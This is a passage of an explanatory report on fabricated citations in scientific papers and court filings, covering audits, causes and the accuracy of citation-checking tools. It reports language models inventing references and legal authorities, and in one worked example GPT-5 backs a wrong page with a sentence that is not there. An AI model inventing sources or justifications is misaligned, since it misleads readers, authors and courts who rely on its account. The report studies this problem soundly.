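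For each one, their program fetched the article with that number and compared it with the citing paper's description of it. Where the two disagreed, further filters removed formatting problems, and a language model screened out references that only abbreviated or garbled a real title. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They recorded a reference error if the cited title appeared in any of these, and a fabrication if it didn't.

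They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share grew to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers as flat at about four throughout 2023. It reached 56.9 in early 2026. Since one paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, each affected paper in early 2026 had between one and two fabricated references on average.

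Three reviewers checked 500 of the program's decisions without knowing what it had decided, and estimated its precision at 91%. At that rate, around 360 of the 4,046 it flagged as fake may be real sources. The test did not measure recall, the share of all fakes that the program caught, so the number it missed is unknown.

Other specialists had reservations. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called it "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper depends on from incidental ones. Topaz makes that distinction when deciding what should happen to a paper, and thinks a correction may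 be enough when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, but one article had 18 among its 30 references.

### Why the two results differ

Zhao estimates that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated. Topaz and his colleagues found 4,046 fakes, or 0.004% of the references they checked, a rate about 65 times lower. Part of the gap exists because Zhao's figure is for August 2025, while Topaz's is an average over three years that includes all of 2023, when fakes were rare. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and his colleagues found 51.3 fakes per 10,000 papers, which is 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao's estimate is still about twenty times higher.

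Most of the rest probably comes from which references were eligible. Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so a reference to it can carry one only if a person or a program has attached another paper's number. The rule therefore probably removed most of the fakes before any references were checked. Topaz and colleagues describe the excluded 23% as mainly websites, books and reports, but that group would also include any invented journal article without a number.

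A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article made this argument and suggested that publishers' matching software had attached many of the wrong numbers. The reader also searched for reference lists that name "Doe J" and "Smith J" as co-authors, and reported over 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials science journal outside the audit's scope, had at least nine apparently fake references.

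The two results are compatible if the excluded references were fabricated much more often than the rest. With a rate of 0.013% among references with identifiers, an overall rate of 0.27% would require about 1.1% of the excluded references to be fabricated. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it.

The audits also used different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only after it had failed every filter and every search, and their language model may have misclassified some fakes as garbled versions of real titles. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole excess, including references that no investigator could have proved fake. So Topaz's number is better read as a minimum, and Zhao's as an estimate of the total with an uncertain margin. Zhao's figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to check a biomedical reference list. With around 50 references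 per paper, it implies about one fabrication for every seven papers.

### What caused the rise

Neither audit can show how a particular fake got into a paper. Topaz and colleagues say their analysis cannot determine the cause, but they mention careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes (Practical Neurology, *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature*, 2026). They thought one pattern pointed to a mill: the same two core co-authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria (CIDRAP, *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, 2026). These explanations overlap because mills can also use language models.

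The timing fits AI as the cause, but less closely than Topaz and colleagues suggest. They argue that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission, so papers written with the help of language models would have appeared from mid-2024. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 200 days after that was June 2023. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise also began in mid-2024 in preprints, which don't have the journal delay. They suggest that the later rise came from newer features, such as AI search and research assistants that assemble reference lists automatically.

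Zhao and colleagues also have more direct evidence. They used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how heavily authors had used language models. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers. That correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained, but the steady rate before 2023, the sharp rise afterwards and the link to AI-assisted writing are hard to account for without language models.

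The fakes are also thinly spread. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors seem to be mixing a few of a chatbot's suggestions into otherwise sound reference lists. They tended to be inexperienced. Last-named authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

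An author who cites a reference that a model invented may not have got it from a model. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, traced one fabricated reference in a 2025 conference paper to an early version of another group's preprint, which contained exactly the same reference. Ansari thinks a model learned it from the preprint, but the conference paper's author could equally have copied it by hand.

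### Smaller audits of conferences

Computer scientists have audited their own conferences by checking suspicious references one by one. Ansari's data come from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. The company scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper.

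*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) checked 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. It found 30 fake references in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium had the most, with three in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

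| Conference | Papers examined | Papers with a fabricated reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.3% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| EMNLP alone, 2025 | 4,167 | 154 | 3.7% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | about 300 | 7 | 2.3% |

Small differences between these rows mean little, because the studies define fabrication differently. Sakai and colleagues looked only at references that appeared to cite the ACL conferences or arXiv, so they would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal. Denny and colleagues counted real titles with invented authors as fakes, and these made up 17 of their 30. A check of titles alone, like Zhao's, would have missed all 17.

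The increase within the ACL group is more reliable because one team applied the same method to both years. It may be continuing. Badalova and Mayr (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during their final checks.

These audits also show that when fabrications are rare, people have to check many flagged items to find a few. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 2,950 papers, but a manual check found fabrications in only 295. Denny and colleagues narrowed their references to 464 suspects, of which 434 did not meet their definition of a fabrication. Many apparent errors were faults in the publisher's own records, such as an author's surname split in two by stray spaces.

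### Counting what judges write about

No comparable audit of court filings seems to exist. The usual source is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin has kept since 2025. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough for a case to be included. Charlotin says that the database doesn't cover all fake citations and that the total must be higher.

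The list has grown quickly. It had 712 decisions by 29 December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. For the United States alone, Langham (2026) reports 11 cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026, and interprets this as a rapid acceleration of errors. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, also cited the list as evidence that the problem "shows no sign of abating."

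But a fake citation enters the database only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose 1,000 filings with fake cases reach the courts in one year and judges write about 5% of them. The database gains 50 entries. If 2,000 arrive the next year and judges write about 20%, it gains 400, which is eight times as many entries from only twice as many bad filings.

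Detection very likely improved. Judges and lawyers now know that chatbots invent cases, and Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel have learned to ask for their costs when they expose one, which gives them a reason to look up every citation. Charlotin's own searching also affects the count. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gives the database's total as 2,203 in October 2026, with 1,264 from that year. That leaves 939 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database held at the end of December 2025, so he must have added the extra ones later.

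The numbers have recently been falling, but the same delay makes the fall hard to interpret. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first half or so of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He may well be right, but he has had the least time to add cases from the recent quarters. The count for 2025 and earlier grew by about a third after the year ended, and if the third quarter's count did the same, it would pass the first quarter's. Judges may also have tired of writing about a familiar problem.

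"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. According to Liu and colleagues, American federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so the decisions he has found are a tiny fraction of litigation. The database cannot show how many fakes went unnoticed, as *Epps* and *Hodge* did in the trial court.

### How often models invent legal authorities

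A controlled test doesn't depend on someone noticing the fabrications, because the researchers can check everything the model writes. Liu and colleagues gave eight models the same 92 drafting prompts, modelled on real filings that had got people into trouble. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with another name.

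GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The husband's brief in *Shahid* had 15 citations. Briefs with that many citations would average about one fake each at GPT-5.1's rate, and one for every five briefs at GPT-4o's.

GPT-3.5 cited mostly famous cases, with a median of over 500 later citations each, and the newer models cited a wider range. This difference can't fully explain the increase, even though models are less accurate about obscure sources, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases and had the lowest error rates. The newer models also put more citations in each document, which gives the reader more to check even at the same error rate.

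These percentages can't be compared directly with some others. *Commit or Abstain?* cites earlier research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries, whereas Liu's figure is a share of citations.

GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the evidence on newer models is encouraging but indirect. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law, and one part of the test required them to cite statutes from memory. The 13 proprietary models and two open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, invented almost none of the sections they cited. Small open models did much worse. Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of its citations, and a group of models built for Thai invented between 2% and 24%. Across all 33 models, four-fifths of the fabrications named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

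A country's statutes are a far smaller body of text than American case law, and their section numbers are easier to predict than a case's volume and page numbers. So a model that has stopped inventing Thai statutes could still invent American cases. Nobody seems to have publicly tested Liu's prompts, or similar ones, on the models that lawyers and litigants were using at the end of 2026.

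## Checking that a cited source exists

An editor or law clerk has to judge the citations in a particular document, however often the newest models invent sources in general. The easiest thing to check about each citation is whether its source exists. A program can do most of this work by comparing a few words and numbers with the records in a register. But fabrications are so rare that even a program with a small error rate will flag more genuine references than fake ones, and a person then has to sort them out.

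### The procedure and what goes wrong at each step

The program first extracts the references from the document. In a court filing, they are spread through the text and footnotes. In a scientific paper, they are listed at the end, but most papers circulate as PDFs, which store the position of each character on the page and can lose the spaces and breaks between them. Two references may run together, or a table row may end up in the list. The authors' source files, if available, are safer to read because they mark where each reference starts.

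The next step is parsing, which splits each reference into its title, authors, year, journal and any identifier. Zhao and colleagues checked many of their unmatched references by hand and found that the main causes were titles the program had extracted incorrectly and sources that weren't academic. Dealing with these problems removed about two-thirds of the initial failures.

Many references carry an identifier, such as an arXiv number or a DOI (a permanent code that a publisher registers for a work). The program resolves it by asking the issuing system which work the code belongs to. A genuine reference can fail this check if the author mistyped a digit. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found that it can also fail if it uses a code from the computing publisher ACM that starts with 10.5555. These codes look like DOIs but are unregistered, so they never resolve.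 Checking only that a DOI resolves also misses many false references, because they have no DOI or have a working one that belongs to another work. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested citation checkers on a mixture of genuine and false references, and a program that only resolved DOIs caught 22% of the false ones.

A working code may belong to a different work, so the program has to compare the registered title and authors with the cited ones. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes a dental paper that credited the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac with an article he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors later explained that the corrupted citation came from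 a language model's suggestion.

Titles rarely match letter for letter, so the program has to measure how similar they are. İlter used the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and is 100% when they are identical. A score of 85% or more counted as a match, and a score between 50% and 85% as a partial match. A threshold like this can match titles of different papers. "A Survey of Large Language Models in Medicine" and the same title ending in "Finance" score above 85%, though they would be different papers. To prevent such matches, İlter also required every substantive word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the registered one. A threshold can also miss a real paper if the reference shortens its title. Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with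 ID", which is probably a shortened version of a real and much longer title.

Authors and dates need similar tolerance. A preprint may change its title between versions and come out in a journal a year later. Registers also leave fields blank. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) treats a missing field as neither confirming nor contradicting the citation. A program that only counts matching fields will wrongly treat a blank as a mismatch.

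If no identifier has confirmed the reference, the program searches for the title in several registers, because none is complete. According to Topaz and colleagues, PubMed has about 37 million records, Crossref more than 160 million DOIs, and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarship, more than 250 million works. Searching more registers helps only if the program combines the results well. In the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine references when it worked from memory, and 43% when it could look them up. Models with lookup tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one register had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging only references that are absent from all the registers or that clearly contradict a record, and having a person check the other doubtful ones.

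Where to search also depends on the kind of source. Tong and colleagues' program looks for books in Google Books and for web pages at the cited address. When they removed this sorting by type, the program's score, which both misses and false alarms lower, fell by eight points on a 100-point scale.

A person has to check the remaining references. For the *Nature* analysis, journalists tried the link or DOI, searched the web, and then looked in the archives of the cited journal. Searching the archive often settles the matter because it shows whether the article is in the given volume and on the given pages. A commercial tool had picked out the 100 most suspicious of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists found an invalid reference in 65 of the 100. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear after a manual search.

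### Found, not found and not checked

Those 13 papers illustrate why a checker needs three possible outcomes: it found the source, it searched properly and didn't find it, or it couldn't check. The third applies when a register doesn't respond, the entry is too damaged to search for, or no available register covers that kind of source. During İlter's audit, the computer-science index DBLP refused automated requests, and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. A program that counted each unanswered query as "not found" would have reported genuine papers as possible fabrications.

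The legal version of the check is simpler, because the volume, reporter and page of an American case already work as an identifier. A developer can send the text of a brief to CourtListener, and the service extracts the case citations and looks each one up among 18,119,492 in its database. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five replies, which fit the three outcomes fairly well:

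| Code | Meaning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation leads to a decision | Found |
| 300 | It leads to more than one decision | Found, but a person must choose |
| 404 | The citation is well formed, but the database has no match | Searched for and not found |
| 400 | The reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Could not be checked |
| 429 | The request exceeded the limit of 250 citations | Could not be checked |

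A code of 300 can have an innocent cause. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of these have a case on that page. An unknown reporter is more suspicious, since the Free Law Project believes it has identified every abbreviation in American case law.

The lookup uses the citation's numbers and returns the name of the case it finds, so the user still has to compare that name with the one in the brief. For the *Miller v. Miller* that the husband cited in *Shahid*, it would presumably return *Miller v. State* with a code of 200. It does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id." A 404 is weaker evidence that a case doesn't exist if the decision is unpublished, because CourtListener may not have it. Hicks notes that the free web page, unlike the developers' service, checks one citation at a time.

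Lawyers sometimes try to explain an invented case as a misprint for a real one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a brief had cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" and "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962", neither of which exists. The attorney said these were typographical errors for *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198, and *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098. The names are similar, but both volume and page numbers differ, and the real cases did not support the points for which the brief had cited the invented ones. The attorney and a colleague eventually conceded that AI was probably the source. The court suspended both from practising before it for six months, mainly because of their false explanations. A checker should therefore treat a similar name with different numbers as a lead for a person to follow, not as a match.

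Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes an open-source checker that extracts the case citations from a filing, verifies that they are authentic and tests whether they support the text, all in about eight minutes per document. The team tried it on 26 public filings that contained false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates.

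### The audit that found its own mistakes

Errors in the early steps of checking scientific papers' citations can create the appearance of mass fabrication. In January 2026 İlter posted an audit of 50 recent survey papers about language models. Survey papers review other people's work, so later authors often reuse their reference lists. The audit program extracted 5,514 citations and classified 939 of them (17.0%) as "phantoms" that led to no work, which İlter took as a sign of endemic fabrication. After a reader asked how the 17% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures, İlter rechecked the program and the data, and in November replaced the paper with a second version that withdrew the figure.

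Most of the phantoms were genuine references that the program had damaged while reading the PDFs. When the space after a DOI disappeared, the program treated the next word as part of the DOI and tried to resolve a code ending in ".URLhttps". Of the 154 citations it had labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost their endings. İlter traced 731 of the 939 phantoms to an entry in the authors' source files, and an automatic check of those entries confirmed 652 of them. The other 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables, captions and broken lines. None of the 939 was a fabrication. The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained most of the fabrications that İlter later found.

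For the second version, İlter took the bibliographies from the authors' LaTeX files, the marked-up text from which most of arXiv's PDFs are made. This produced 9,281 references from all 50 papers. İlter set aside 261 web pages, software packages and similar items, and eight references that the program could not check. Of the remaining 9,012, the program confirmed 8,645 and identified 41 real works with a faulty identifier. That left 326 for manual review:

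| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real work, as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Blog post, technical report, thesis or similar | 79 |
| Real work missing from the registers | 19 |
| Real work with a damaged entry | 18 |
| Chimeric reference | 9 |
| No trace of the work, probably invented | 4 |
| Real work with an altered title or author name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

The 13 fabrications are the nine chimeric references and the four that left no trace. They make up 0.14% of the 9,012 references, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. Finding each one took about 25 manual reviews.

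The program's categories were a poor guide to which references were fabricated. It had sorted the 326 into 277 partial matches, 37 references it could not find, and 12 whose identifier belonged to another work. Eight of the 13 fabrications were among the partial matches, and only five were among the other 49 references, where someone looking for fakes would start. A chimeric reference takes much of its title from a real paper, so it scores about as well as a genuine reference with a dropped phrase or a misprint.

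One of the nine chimeric references was to Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues. It had an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title, but it had the real paper's arXiv number. A second chimeric reference also had the correct number for the work it distorted. A program that checked only whether the identifier resolved would have passed both.

Comparing authors did not help much either, because the program could do so only after finding the real paper. For five of the nine chimeric references, it could not find the paper from the altered title. The program found 67 references whose titles matched a known paper but whose authors differed, and only four of them were fabrications.

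The true rate in these papers may be higher than 0.14%. İlter's program accepted a reference if the title matched, and compared authors only for the 326 references it had failed to confirm. A reference with an exact real title and invented authors would have been among the 8,645 that passed. Fakes of this type are common elsewhere, making up 17 of the 30 that Denny and colleagues found. In 185 of the 252 hallucinated citations that Tong and colleagues traced to a real work, only the authors were wrong. İlter also worked without a second reviewer, and judged 280 of the 326 references from the record the program had found and from general knowledge, without a separate search.

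Some audits that read PDFs remain credible despite the extraction errors. Zhao and colleagues read about two-fifths of their arXiv papers from PDFs, but they subtract the failure rate from earlier years, which removes any such errors that stayed constant over time.

### Five tools and 104 references

Several free programs can check a reference list. In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on three documents with 104 references in total. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 sound.

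| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references, and HalRef flagged three-quarters. HalRef is designed for papers in the two-column ACL conference format, which may partly explain this. The tools that caught the most problems, RefChecker and CheckIfExist, flagged about half the sound references. Badalova and Mayr blame extraction from PDFs, gaps in the registers, limits on automated queries and awkward set-up, and recommend using the results only as a first screening.

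### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

In this test, nearly a third of the references were problematic. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for biomedical articles, a list of 10,000 contains 27 fabricated references and 9,973 genuine ones. A tool that performed as RefChecker did would catch about 26 of the fabricated references (32/33) but also flag about 5,060 of the genuine ones (36/71). Only about one in 190 flagged references would be fabricated, and someone would have to check more than half the list by hand.

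In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fabrications the tool detects and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so *f* = *bd* / (1 − *b*). With a base rate of 0.27% and 95% detection, the false-positive rate must be 0.0027 × 0.95 / 0.9973, or about 0.26%. At that rate, the tool would catch about 26 of the 27 fabrications and wrongly flag about 26 of the 9,973 genuine references. RefChecker's false-positive rate in the test was about 200 times higher.

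The test is too small to give precise rates. With 71 sound references, RefChecker's false-positive rate could plausibly be between 39% and 62%, and even 39% would mean about 3,900 false flags per 10,000 sound references. Badalova and Mayr's "problematic" category includes fabricated references as well as those with wrong titles, unresolved DOIs, mismatched journals or mistakes about whether a paper had been published. The test therefore doesn't show what share of outright fabrications each tool would catch.

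A test of 71 references is also too small to identify a good enough tool. One false flag would be a rate of 1.4%. To show with 95% confidence that its false-flag rate is below 0.26%, a tool would have to check about 1,150 sound references without a false flag.

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a test on the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero found at NeurIPS. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

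### Larger tests

Tong and colleagues used a much larger set of 3,356 real-world citations, 467 fake and 2,889 genuine. They compared their program, CiteAnchor, with several others, including CiteAudit, whose developers had assembled the test set. The last column below applies each program's rates to 10,000 references, 27 of them fabricated.

| Checker | Fakes caught (of 467) | Genuine citations flagged (of 2,889) | Expected flags per 10,000: fake and genuine |
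|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 338 | 1,358 | 20 and 4,690 |
| CiteAudit, using Gemini 3 Flash | 444 | 149 | 26 and 510 |
| CiteAnchor, using GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 | 54 | 22 and 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone, without any search | 120 | 54 | 7 and 190 |

CiteAnchor is much better than the five free tools. Out of 10,000 references, it would flag some 200 for a person to check, and about one flag in ten would be right. It would miss about five of the 27 fabrications. For half the flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall to less than an eighth of its current 1.9%. As in the smaller test, "fake" includes serious errors in references to real works, so CiteAnchor's detection rate for completely invented references could be different.

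The 47% false-positive rate reported for GPTZero is hard to reconcile with how the tool has performed in use. Tong and colleagues took the figure from CiteAudit's developers, who had a competing product, and did not run GPTZero themselves. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and flagged 9,000 (1.3%) for manual checking, so its false-positive rate there must have been far below 47%. The company may have used a different version or a stricter threshold for the conference.

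Kim and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a test set of 2,526 references. Most of the false references were altered versions of genuine entries. The 13 checkers they ranked had false-positive rates from 4.3% to 70%. They assume that about 2% of references are false, a much higher base rate than Zhao's, but even at that rate only about 16% of the best checker's flags would be correct.

Kim and colleagues got better results by combining two methods. A conventional program, bibtex-updater, checked the references first, and a language model then investigated only those the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this caught 99% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. They treat these results as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. At Zhao's base rate, the combined method would produce about 370 false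 flags for every 27 correct ones.

A checker can achieve a far lower false-positive rate by flagging only the strongest cases. In their strict audit, Topaz and colleagues wrongly flagged an estimated 360 of 97.1 million references, or roughly four per million. This approach probably misses many fakes, because filters that accept garbled titles will also accept many chimeric ones. Eight of the 13 fabrications in İlter's study resembled real titles so closely that such filters might miss them.

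### Who gets wrongly flagged

False positives mostly affect authors who cite sources that the registers cover poorly. Apart from real papers that the program had failed to match, the largest group in İlter's review was grey literature, such as reports, theses, blog posts and other work published outside journals and academic presses. Another 19 references were to real scholarly works missing from the registers. Books and older articles often have no DOI, so checking them depends entirely on the title search.

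Language can also make a citation hard to check. The organisers of ICLR (2026) reported that their automated system had a "significant false positive rate", and gave the example of authors who had translated a foreign title into English. The 13 papers that *Nature*'s journalists could not settle included references to regional journals in other languages. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a checker with a separate category for ambiguous cases, such as author names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and non-academic sources that no bibliographic index could confirm.

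Recent papers are also hard to check, especially for a language model working from memory. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in Kim and colleagues' main test and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, which it was less likely to have seen in training. Looking the papers up only partly solves this, because registers take time to add new work.

The published error rates probably understate these problems. Kim and colleagues' main test uses English-language references from five machine-learning conferences, a field that the registers cover well. Of the 423 hallucinated citations that Tong and colleagues tried to trace to a source, only four were to books. A historian who cites pamphlets and regional archives, or a lawyer who cites foreign treatises, could expect more false flags than these tests found, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

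Kim and colleagues point out that every flag is an accusation against a named author, and *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which deals with student dissertations, recommends manual review instead of automatic rejection. Large conferences have also used manual review. ACL had human experts confirm each flagged reference in its accepted papers. At ICLR, at least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Software flagged citations in about 1,000 ICLR manuscripts, according to Naddaf and Quill, and *Source or It Didn't Happen* draws on 647 that the organisers rejected for fabricated references. If those were all the rejections, the reviewers cleared about a third of the flagged manuscripts.

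## Checking that the source says what it is cited for

One court filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* at volume 217, page 309 of the Federal Rules Decisions and quoted the opinion as saying that a lawyer's "duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case exists, and its name, volume and page all match, so the citation would pass any lookup. But the quotation does not appear in the opinion, according to *Is this Citation on Point?*, which takes the example from Charlotin's database.

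To catch an error like this, a checker has to obtain the full text of the source, find the right passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Any of these steps can fail, and the full text of many sources isn't freely available.

### The steps

The checker first isolates the claim the source is supposed to support. One sentence may make two claims with a source for each, or a claim may start in the sentence before the one with the citation. Cautious wording matters too, since a study that reports a possible link supports "may cause" but not "causes". *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a program that isolates cited claims across a whole manuscript for peer reviewers. In a test on eight manuscripts, it matched claims to citations correctly 86% of the time.

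The next step is to obtain the source. The program found a free full text for 571 of 992 references (57.6%). It did much better in computer science and physics (86% each) than in biomedicine (35%). More than half of the references it failed to obtain had no free copy anywhere. Reviewers who tried the program noticed that for some paywalled papers it read only the free opening pages and then marked the claim as unsupported, when it should have reported that it could not check the claim.

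Then the checker has to find the passage. The program picks out the three most promising ones. These included the passage that human annotators had marked for the claim 98% of the time when the program searched abstracts, but 68% of the time when it searched complete papers. Missing a passage can make a sound citation look unsupported. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 73 of 100 biomedical citations correctly when the researchers gave it the marked passages, and 64 when it had only the three the program found.

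A simple program can compare any quotation in the claim with the source word for word. The program has to allow for line breaks, scanning errors and the brackets and ellipses that writers use to mark changes. In one of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted in legal briefs, a court's phrase "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". A reader checking only the meaning would miss this change, but a word-for-word comparison catches it.

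The checker then classifies the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not addressed by the source. The "partly supported" category causes the most argument. On those 100 biomedical citations, the program's accuracy was 72% if "partly supported" counted as supported, and 32% if it counted as too little information to decide. The test set's annotators had not used a "partly supported" label, so neither figure is the true accuracy.

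Finally, the checker records the passage and its page number, so that another person can confirm the verdict without repeating the search.

### Two worked examples

A legal document in the same study as the *Zubulake* example discusses the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a rule in securities law about warnings that accompany optimistic forecasts. It says the doctrine merely reflects the idea that "statements must be analyzed in context", and cites page 371 of *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*. The case exists, but page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City and doesn't contain the quoted words. Before calling the claim unsupported, the checker searches the rest of the opinion and finds the supporting passage on page 364. The researcher had planted the wrong page number. The verdict is that the case supports the claim but the cited page is wrong, and the record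 should include the passage from page 364.

GPT-5 accepted page 371. As its reason, it gave a sentence that it said was on the page and was not.

The scientific example comes from one of the first studies of misquotation in medicine. A paper referred to "42 patients" in an earlier study. It quoted no words that a checker could compare, but searching the earlier study for the number leads to a passage describing "42 abscesses in 40 patients". The number is correct but counts abscesses rather than patients, so a checker would mark the claim as partly supported.

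The same study found a worse error, in which some authors wrote that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Those sources neither support nor contradict the claim, which may well be true.

### How often human authors misreport their sources

Both medical examples appear in Baethge and Jergas (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. In this field, a "quotation" is any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked a total of about 32,000 statements in medical publications against their cited sources. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way. About half of these errors (8.0% of all statements) were major, which usually means that the source did not support the claim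 at all.

Older estimates were higher, but authors have not become more careful. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, gave a total error rate of 25.4%. Many of the studies behind that figure had divided the number of errors by the number of references, which overstates the rate because authors use each reference about 1.56 times on average. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* corrected for the same problem and got 14.5% instead of 24.1%. When Baethge and Jergas applied their newer method to the 28 studies behind the 2015 figure, the rate was 17.0%. They found no trend in the error rate across statements published from 1984 to 2022.

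Error rates vary widely around the average, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere. Still, about 83% is a reasonable estimate of how often medical authors got their sources right before language models. The best AI research system in Onweller and colleagues' strict test scored 77%.

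### Tests on legal citations

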